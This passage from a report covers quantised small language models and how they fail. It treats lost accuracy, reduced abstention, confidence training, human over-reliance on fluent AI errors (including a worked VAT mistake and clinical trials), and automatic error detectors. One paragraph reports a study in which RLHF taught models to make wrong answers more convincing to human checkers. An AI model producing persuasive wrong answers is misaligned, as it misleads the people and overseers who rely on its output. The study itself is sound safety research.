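The real figures for Llama 3.1 8B with 2-bit GPTQ weights are similar. Its accuracy on PopQA was 1.05 per cent. It gave wrong answers to 97.3 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly before compression, and its median confidence in those wrong answers was about 0.03. However, confidence does not always fall in time to act as a warning. With OmniQuant, another 2-bit method, it stayed around 0.4 although accuracy was below 2 per cent.

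The rescaling also makes ECE less informative here. The researchers fitted it separately for each compressed model before calculating ECE, which removes much of any general overconfidence. The changes in overall ECE were correspondingly small, from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.4. An organisation that uses a downloaded model without this correction can't assume the model's scores will be as well calibrated.

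Expected calibration error (ECE) is useful only alongside accuracy and a count of lost answers. A model can also score well on ECE by giving every answer the same moderate confidence, if that confidence matches its overall accuracy, but this doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

### Fewer abstentions after quantisation

Quantisation can also make a model less likely to indicate that it lacks the information to answer a question. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and the 3.8B Phi-3.5-mini on 12,148 multiple-choice questions, none of which gave enough information to answer. For example, a model might be given a text about an older and a younger job applicant and have to choose which of them was bad with computers. The right choice was always "cannot be determined" or something similar.

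On average, the models abstained 76.4 per cent of the time at 16 bits and 63.1 per cent at 3 bits. The share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 to 24.2 per cent. The only other option was to name the person who did not fit the stereotype, so the share of those answers must have risen from about 6 to about 13 per cent. Rath and Maliakkal interpret the result as a return to stereotypes from the training text, but the additional answers split almost evenly between the two people. The figures are better evidence of a drop in abstentions than of an increase in prejudice.

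The change was much smaller at 4 bits. The researchers ran every question five times and looked at those for which the original model never gave a stereotyped answer. The table shows the percentage of these questions that had at least one stereotyped answer after quantisation.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8B | 0.5 | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
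| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The models answered with some randomness, so a few of these changes would have appeared even without compression. The figures at 8 bits, where rounding does little, suggest that chance explains less than 1 per cent. The increase at 4 bits is therefore probably real, though modest. Phi-3.5-mini changed the most at 3 bits, perhaps because it is smaller, but it also comes from a different model family.

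Perplexity, a common quality check, would not have correctly ranked the models by how many new stereotyped answers they gave. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. At 4 bits, Mistral's perplexity rose by 2.8 per cent, the smallest increase of the three models, yet Mistral had the most new stereotyped answers. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how often a quantised model would invent a missing figure in a report.

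### Training a small model to report its confidence

Developers can train a small model to report its confidence much more accurately. Wu, Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They first tried the penalty scheme directly, stating a different threshold t in the prompt for each problem and scoring the answer accordingly. This failed because the model hardly changed how often it abstained when the threshold changed, and it abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

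Their second method removed the threshold from the prompt. The model gave an answer and a confidence p between 0 and 1, and the reward was the average over all possible thresholds, assuming that it would abstain whenever p was below the threshold. After some rescaling, the average works out as 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is:

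2pq − p²

The average reward is highest when the model's reported confidence, p, equals its true chance of being right, q. If that chance is 60 per cent, reporting 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, compared with about 0.24 for reporting 0.95 and 0.27 for reporting 0.3. When p = q, the average reward is q², so it also rises as the model gets more answers right.

The researchers trained the model only on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on how answers are grouped. For comparison, they simply asked leading systems from 2025 for their confidence.

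| Model | BeyondAIME: right | BeyondAIME: calibration error | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 29.1% | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained for confidence | 39.5% | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.43 | 54.5% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.10 |

On mathematics, the 4B model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5 but was almost as well calibrated. When one of a model's right answers was compared with one of its wrong answers, the right answer had the higher confidence 90 per cent of the time for the 4B model and 71 per cent for GPT-5. This is strong evidence that a small model can give useful confidence scores even for a task it does poorly.

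The result for facts is much less impressive. On SimpleQA, the trained model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was itself badly calibrated, and remained well behind GPT-5. It got only 5.8 per cent of answers right, and its calibration error of 0.46 implies that its average stated confidence was around 50 per cent. The error had fallen from 0.82, which partly supports the argument by Wu, Liu and colleagues that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects, but the model's stated confidence on facts is still too inaccurate to trust.

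Confidence in individual steps is harder to get right than confidence in the whole answer. In one version, the model rated each step of its solution, and training used the product of the ratings. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. That could be a sensible figure for a wrong solution, but every faulty step would still be rated at 80 per cent. Training on the lowest rating instead encouraged the model to give the weakest step a low rating. The calibration error for steps was 0.46 before training, 0.31 after training on the product and 0.26 after training on the lowest rating. GPT-5 judged which steps were right, so its mistakes may have affected these figures.

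A model trained this way would need another test after quantisation. Rath and Maliakkal's models had also learned to respond that a question could not be answered, and they did so less often when quantised to 3 bits.

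## Why readers miss fluent errors

Most people who use a language model see only its text, without a confidence score that could point them to the answers most likely to be wrong. They can judge an answer by how it reads, which is a poor guide, or check it, which can take as long as doing the work themselves. In experiments, people often accept a machine's wrong suggestions, and some abandon their own correct answers to do so. How often this happens varies widely with the task, the reader and the experiment's design.

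### One wrong step in a short solution

Suppose a company books a training course for £1,800, including value added tax (VAT) at 20 per cent. It can reclaim the tax, and a grant pays 60 per cent of the remaining cost. A manager asks a model what the company will pay in the end and receives this solution:

1. The invoice is £1,800, including VAT at 20 per cent.
2. The VAT is 20 per cent of £1,800, which is £360.
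3. After the company reclaims the VAT, the course costs £1,800 − £360 = £1,440.
4. The grant pays 60 per cent of £1,440, which is £864.
5. The company pays £1,440 − £864 = £576.

The second step is wrong because the £1,800 already includes VAT, so it is 120 per cent of the price before VAT. That price is £1,800 ÷ 1.2 = £1,500, which makes the VAT £300, the grant £900 and the company's share £600.

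The second step looks fine because the tax rate is right and 20 per cent of £1,800 is £360. A calculator would confirm every line. The final figure is only £24 too low, so it doesn't look odd either. To find the error, the manager has to ask what the 20 per cent is a percentage of. Working backwards would also expose it, since adding 20 per cent to £1,440 gives £1,728 instead of £1,800. That takes one multiplication, but the manager has to think of doing it. The more dependable check is to solve the problem independently and compare the totals, which uses up most of the time the model saved.

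Longer solutions are harder to check. If one step in 20 is wrong, a reader who examines five steps at random has a 25 per cent chance of including it. If the reader would recognise the error half the time, the chance of catching it is 12.5 per cent. In general, checking k of n steps finds a single error with probability

(k / n) × d

where d is the chance of recognising the error when looking straight at it. Checking every step makes k/n equal to 1 but does nothing for d. A manager who doesn't know how to take VAT out of a price will probably approve the solution however carefully they read it.

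The effort of checking also affects whether people try. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to confirm independently. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip the check when under mental strain.

### Confident wording as a cue

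A reader who doesn't check an output can still judge it by how sure the model sounds. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested whether sounding sure is a reliable sign of accuracy and whether people rely on it.

In one study, researchers had GPT-4o and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, using phrases that expressed certainty or doubt. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording such as "I am 100% sure it is". The Llama models were about equally accurate whether their wording was strong, moderate or weak, so readers could not use it to judge which answers to trust.

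The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers per language for a quiz of very hard geography questions. Participants saw each question with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. Each person did 30 questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese. The table shows the percentage of strongly worded replies that participants relied on, and the percentage of the models' strongly worded answers in the first test that were wrong.

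| Language | People relied on strong wording | GPT-4o wrong | Llama 70B wrong | Llama 8B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66 | 11 | 36 | 38 |
| French | 55 | 16 | 43 | 63 |
| German | 62 | 15 | 66 | 77 |
| Japanese | 79 | 15 | 53 | 70 |

Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. For the 8B Llama in English, this gives 0.66 × 0.38, or about 25 per cent. The result does not measure how well people detect a small model's errors, because the researchers use the same reliance rate for all three models, and it comes from participants who never saw an answer they could have recognised as wrong.

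Hedging made people more cautious, but they relied even more on replies with no expression of confidence, such as "The answer is...", than on strongly worded ones. This matters because models seldom express doubt unless a user asks them to. The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. GPT-4o used weak wording in 59 per cent of its Japanese answers, but participants were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English.

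In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's answers with explanations overestimated how often the model was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

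Training can make wrong answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. People given a few minutes per answer approved more wrong answers to reading and programming questions after the model was trained this way, although it had not become better at the tasks. That result applies to the models and methods of the time. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers does not depend on persuading a person, but it can still reward assured wording if it also uses a scoring model that favours confident answers.

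The evidence on assured wording is stronger than the evidence on fluency. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* states that fluent explanations make advice more credible. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, fluent language plausibly increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers in polished and clumsy prose and compare how many they caught in each.

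### Errors that depend on knowing the rules

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a suggested value, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.) The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the errors on those language models had made with similar tables.

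| Error in the suggested value | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that did not meet the rules for a valid answer | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table. For the third, they had to apply rules about what counted as a valid figure. More than two-thirds missed this kind, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The mistake in the VAT example is similar, because the arithmetic is correct and only someone who knows the rule can see that a different calculation was needed.

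Overall accuracy was 66 to 68 per cent, but someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57 per cent, because four of the last seven tables, the ones Beck and colleagues scored, had a wrong suggestion. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, so the errors did not slow them down.

In one experiment, half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than the other half. The International AI Safety Report (2026) cites this as evidence of automation bias, but it leaves out that the requirement also made people reject fewer correct suggestions, and that their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. Requiring corrections is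 still a poor choice where missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct suggestion.

People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants completed the attitude survey. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

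It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This result fits poorly with the International AI Safety Report's statement that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. However, participants who missed the errors in the first three tables had no reason to become more careful.

### When people can see the errors

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed people which of an AI tool's attempts had failed, so they did not have to detect the errors themselves. The 577 participants watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

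The average bid was 27 cents after one failure in ten, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen, a try would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. The bids fell by only 6 cents, while the value of a try would fall by 20. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected to do better or worse than the demonstration.

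The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the experiment measured willingness to pay, it can't show how many errors people would have found on their own. It does suggest that missed errors do further harm, since people can only lower their trust in response to errors they notice.

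### Wrong advice to doctors

The participants in these experiments were paid online volunteers, and most probably had no expertise in the task. Wrong advice also affects doctors, even though they know their subject and are used to weighing evidence.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

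| | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss in reasoning score is 8.3 to 19.7 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points.

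However, every group in the trial received AI advice, so the trial cannot separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of help from correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI advice. They were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer before and after seeing an AI system's advice, which showed directly when they changed their minds. The system searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then gave an answer with citations. Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw the advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed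 23 right ones to wrong.

The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported the system's answer. The table shows what they did when only they or only the system had been right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the advice | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, physician wrong: switched to the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Advice wrong, physician right: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

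Judging the citations was useful, since the system was right on 93 per cent of questions where most physicians saw support and on 66 per cent of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These counts are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so physicians who already found the advice convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

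Seeing the model's reasoning does not reliably help readers catch errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians whose first model answer was biased did no better after they saw the chain of thought. The estimates are far too imprecise to show the size of the effect, and one odds ratio had a confidence interval from about 7 to 6,900. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

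### Why some experts resist

Other experiments have found little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found it and four that did not, although the nine include one study listed twice. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Some other studies of experts on such tasks did find automation bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker than in the remaining studies.

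Most of the stronger evidence came from online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two other studies used people with relevant training but gave them tasks unlike their usual work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that these participants had little reason to try hard, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly and nothing depended on their answers. Many of the tasks also involved predicting the future, which is harder to check than a claim about the data on the screen.

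This explanation is plausible, but motivation, knowledge and type of task all changed together, so the survey can't show which one matters most. Only twelve of the studies it reviewed recruited the experts the system was intended for.

Two studies of specialists reading medical images suggest opposite conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

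| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, even though mammograms were the radiologists' own kind of work.

In a trial of a model for reading lung tissue slides, by contrast, wrong advice rarely did harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings with AI assistance. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and 12 of those met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is 0.2 per cent of all readings and 10 per cent of those where the model was wrong. The second figure is the fairer one, and it is still low. Specialists in both studies could see the image, so access to the evidence does not by itself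 explain the difference. The pathologists saw a real model's mistakes, which may be easier for an expert to recognise than the errors planted in the mammogram study.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that people resist wrong advice when they can quickly form a sound opinion of their own. An accountant would probably see the VAT mistake at once because the second step breaks a familiar rule, but might do no better than anyone else with a table of Scope 3 emissions. In the earlier formula, expertise raises d and means each check takes less effort. But knowledge does not fully protect people, as the physicians and radiologists show, and a convincing source or a good record can lead experts to abandon a correct judgement.

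### From compressed models to missed errors

None of these experiments compared people checking a compressed model's output with people checking output from its full-precision original, so the claim that compression leads readers to miss more errors is an inference from separate findings about models and about readers.

Alimaskina and colleagues' 32B model got 7 per cent of MATH-500 problems wrong at full precision and at least 19 per cent with 2-bit weights, counting only finished traces. If we assume for simplicity that readers catch 60 per cent of the errors from each version, they would miss about 3 wrong answers per 100 from the original and nearly 8 from the compressed version.

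The share of errors that readers miss might change with compression. Repetition or long backtracking in the reasoning trace could make readers suspicious of a heavily compressed model, if the software shows them the trace. Models compressed to 4 bits rarely leave a trace unfinished, so their readers would seldom get that warning. Someone who had learned to trust the original could easily go on trusting the compressed copy, because its extra wrong answers would end as normally as its right ones.

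## What automatic checks catch and miss

Fluent errors give readers little warning, so it makes sense to have software flag doubtful answers first. An automatic check compares an answer with other answers from the same model, the model's own uncertainty, another model's assessment, or a source or calculation outside any model. The check misses an error when both sides of the comparison contain it. Outside evidence is the best protection against this, but it works only for claims that software can look up, run or recalculate.

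### More answers from the same model

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time, so one check, called self-consistency, is to ask it the same question several times and keep the most common answer. The share of answers that agree also serves as a confidence score. If nine of ten attempts at the software invoice come to £583.20, the total is probably right, but if only four do, someone should check it. The model has to choose its tokens with some randomness, because otherwise the answers will be practically identical whether or not they are right.

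Totals are easy to compare, but two sentences can express the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy therefore sorts the answers by meaning. A separate language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The entropy is then

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1. With natural logarithms, H = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80, in units called nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, so a model that repeats one wrong answer ten times passes with the best possible score.

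High entropy isn't proof of an error either. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) analyses ten answers a model gave when asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Five were Saudi Arabia, and the others were Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq. Calculating entropy from these counts gives 1.50 nats, but Kuwait and Qatar are defensible answers, so part of the entropy comes from the loose question. The paper's calculation also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which lowers the result to about 0.52 nats (printed as 0.22 because the paper uses base-10 logarithms). A threshold chosen for one version of the score therefore won't work for another.

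Researchers rate detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.79 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It scored only 0.61 to 0.71 on MMLU, which tests academic subjects.

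Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked separately at errors that a model repeats. They drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. The table shows the range of AUROC values for four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
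|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Program trained to read the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The last row is for programs trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Semantic entropy was almost bound to do worse, because the researchers picked errors on which every sample agreed. But the other detectors also did worse, even though they don't rely on repeated samples, so a repeated error apparently looks much like knowledge inside the model as well as in its text.

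Errors that a model repeats across samples were about as common in large models as in small ones, or slightly more common, while errors that vary between samples were much rarer in large models. Repeated sampling should therefore catch a larger share of a small model's errors than of a large model's. But it is a relatively heavy load for a laptop, because ten samples take about ten times the computation of one answer and make 45 pairs to compare for meaning.

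### The model's own doubt

Asking a model whether it is sure tends to produce a biased reply, as discussed earlier. Software can instead change the question slightly and check whether the answer changes, which takes less computation than repeated sampling. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) puts each multiple-choice question to a model twice, the second time with "I don't know" as an extra option. The software keeps the answer if it is the same both times and treats the question as unanswered if it changes at all.

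The researchers tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four question sets. The method reduced the share of questions with a wrong answer from 40.25 to 20.12 per cent, but it also withheld some right answers. When the researchers counted those as failures too, the rate fell from 40.25 to 29.44 per cent. Per 1,000 questions, the method removed about 200 wrong answers, or half of the errors, and withheld about 93 right answers, or about 16 per cent of them.

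The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one test, Qwen3 4B switched to it on 2 of the questions it had got wrong and moved to a different substantive answer on 21. The extra option seems to work mainly by making the model change answers in which it had little confidence. The method helped most on hard questions. The combined failure rate fell by more than 25 percentage points on a test where an 8B Llama got only about 32 per cent right, but there was no gain where Qwen3 4B already got about 85 per cent right. The study covered only multiple-choice questions without reasoning traces, and outputs such as an invoice total have no list of options to which "I don't know" could be added.

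Software can also learn which answers to withhold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong. They compared the selector with a simpler filter based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. On TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to 30.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 20.2 per cent for the filter, and 14.5 per cent of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23.0 per cent. Per 1,000 questions, both methods showed about 45 wrong answers, but the selector showed about 264 right ones and the filter about 156.

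The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Terven and colleagues kept the confidence scale they had set on TriviaQA, and under a rule that penalised wrong answers, the selector scored worse than a system that never answered. They also tried to teach the model itself when to abstain, using reinforcement learning, but found no consistent gain.

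### Evidence from outside the model

The result of a recalculation depends on where its inputs come from, not on the model's confidence. The table shows two recalculations of the wrong invoice totals from the beginning of this report. One uses the prices and discount from the price list, and the other uses those in the model's reasoning trace.

| Wrong total | Fault | Inputs from the price list | Inputs from the trace |
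|---|---|---|---|
| £550.80 | Invented 15 per cent discount | Catches it | Passes it |
| £594.00 | Subtracted £45 instead of £54 | Catches it | Catches it |
| £538.20 | Miscopied the final answer | Catches it | Catches it |

The recalculation also needs the right rule. In the training-course example, a program that calculated VAT as 20 per cent of the price including tax would confirm the model's mistake. Someone who knows how to take VAT out of a price has to write the formula, but after that the check costs almost nothing per invoice.

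Running code exposes crashes at once, and tests with known answers expose wrong results for the cases they cover. Suppose a discount should apply to orders of ten or more licences, but a model writes a function that applies it only to orders of more than ten. A test with twelve licences passes, and only a test with exactly ten finds the fault. If the same model also writes the tests, it may repeat the error in them.

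Checking a citation means finding out whether the source exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether it supports the claim. A database search can settle the first, and a text search can settle the second if the full text is available. The third requires a reader or another model, which can make its own errors. A system that checks only whether the source exists will accept a real court judgment or article cited for a claim it doesn't support.

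Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and giving the relevant passages to the model, or to a checker, alongside the question. The passages can supply facts that a small model never learned, and they give the checker something to compare the answer with. Retrieval fails when the search misses the right passage, or when the documents are out of date or contradict each other.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, shows how conflicting documents can defeat a check. The system asked each question three times and once in different words, and counted how many of the answer's main words appeared in the documents. It then calculated a lack-of-support score:

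S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

The score combines the agreement between answers, their similarity after rewording and their overlap with the documents. It rises as these values fall, and the system blocked any answer that scored above 0.55. When two sources contradicted each other and the model should have declined to answer, the check still let through 7 of 10 answers from GPT-4o and from GPT-4o mini, because the models had consistently followed one source. Even the lowest values among these answers, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give a score of 0.54, just under the limit. Overlapping words show that an answer resembles a document, but not that the document settles the question.

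A plain instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient stopped all ten wrong answers from both models, though it made each model decline one of ten questions it could have answered. The instruction was less reliable with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which still answered 38 of 100 questions that came with no documents, while the scoring system blocked every one. This was a small study of ordinary cloud models, but it suggests that a weak model needs a check outside its instructions.

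### A second model as reviewer

Different models often make different mistakes. When the 14B Qwen2.5 gave the same wrong answer every time, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of those questions. On the rest, Llama may have been right, made a different error or given inconsistent answers.

They used this difference to improve their detector. A second model read the first model's answer, and a trained program combined signals from the internal activity of both models. The table shows how the choice of second model affected the AUROC for repeated errors by the 7B Qwen2.5 on science questions.

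| Second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 |

A larger reviewer helped more than a small one, and at each size the model from the other family did slightly better. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best setting ignored the first model's signals. The researchers used a program trained on marked answers to read the reviewers' internal activity. Their results support using a different, stronger model, but they don't show how reliable its written verdict would be if someone pasted an answer into a chatbot and asked whether it was correct.

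Srivastava and colleagues found in tests that small models can be poor at finding the faulty step in a worked solution. Stronger models usually run in the cloud, so organisations may not be able to use them to check confidential documents.

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Models trained on similar text can share a misconception, and the first model's explanation may sway a reviewing model as much as it would a human reader. The lawyer in the next section relied on three rounds of AI review, which for these reasons were not three independent checks.

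### Detectors on quantised models

Most research on error detection uses full-precision models, but Vipulanandan and colleagues compared detectors on models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, with versions at 16, 8 and 4 bits. AUROC fell slightly at lower precision, and the detectors' ranking stayed largely the same. They made the comparison as part of their case for their own detector, which performed best, but the finding that detectors still work at 4 bits doesn't depend on which one is best.

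*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) seems to contradict this. Mittal and Mittal tested four detectors on two 3B models at 4 bits, and the ranking almost reversed between the models. Semantic entropy was the worst detector for Llama 3.2, with an AUROC of 0.69, and the best for Qwen2.5, with 0.89. However, the models got only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions right, so each AUROC depends on a handful of right answers. For Llama, the 95 per cent confidence interval for semantic entropy ran from 0.50 to 0.86. Randomly shuffling four detectors would also produce a reversal this strong one time in six. The study didn't test the models at full precision, so it couldn't show an effect of quantisation even with more data.

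In the same study, counting overlapping words between samples worked about as well as semantic entropy, and it doesn't require a second model to judge meaning. It is worth trying first for short factual answers.

At the other extreme, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROC values of 0.998 and 1.000 for programs that detect hallucinations from the internal activity of 4-bit models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores this high are a reason to examine the test, because Mittal and Mittal cite earlier work showing that several popular hallucination tests include the correct answer in the text the model receives, which makes detection trivial. It is unclear whether that explains these scores, but similar programs did much worse on the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

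Bad marking can also make a good detector look ineffective. On a second set of questions, Mittal and Mittal's automatic marking rated about 60 per cent of the models' answers as correct, although models of this size normally score below 30 per cent. All four detectors then appeared little better than chance. An organisation that tests a detector should have a person mark at least some of the answers.

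### Comparing a compressed model with its original

Detectors examine one answer at a time. An organisation can also test a compressed model before using it, by giving it and the original the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. The best questions are past tasks with known answers, such as 300 invoices that someone has already checked.

Suppose the compressed version gets 30 of these invoices wrong that the original got right, and 10 right that the original got wrong. If b is the number lost, g the number gained and n the number of questions, the change in accuracy and its approximate standard error are:

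change = (g − b) / n  standard error ≈ √(b + g) / n

Here accuracy falls by 6.7 points with a standard error of 2.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the earlier example, the model lost 65 correct answers and gained 55 across 1,000 questions. That is a fall of 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.1, which could easily be due to chance. Running the original model twice shows how many answers change through randomness alone.

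Published scores are a poor substitute for this test. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) collected results for quantised models of 9 to 20 billion parameters and found that many of the reported accuracy losses were smaller than the tests' sampling noise. A standard format can also fail completely on a particular model design. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, 8-bit weights and activations were nearly lossless, but using the 4-bit format NVFP4 in one type of layer made the 8B model produce invalid numbers instead of token scores.

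The test should allow answers as long as those in real use. When Alimaskina and colleagues raised the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens on hard science questions, the full-precision 32B model became more accurate, while the 2-bit version wrote far more but hardly improved. A short limit would have hidden much of the gap. The software should also record whether each trace finished, reached the limit or looped. Across the study's models and tests, accuracy tended to fall more where looping increased more (correlation −0.85). Unfinished traces should count as failures, even if a program can extract a number from them.

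### The same model on different hosts

Many organisations use open models through a hosting company, which may compress them or change other settings. Most of the evidence on this comes from models far larger than 15 billion parameters, but a hosting company can change a small model in the same ways.

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models, users noticed that results varied between hosts. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner reports that Artificial Analysis measured the 120-billion-parameter version scoring 6.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond through Amazon's service than through the best host. He adds that later scores were higher. Willison called for a standard set of tests that hosts and customers could run, and noted that OpenAI had added its own compatibility test. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains how to test any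 host.

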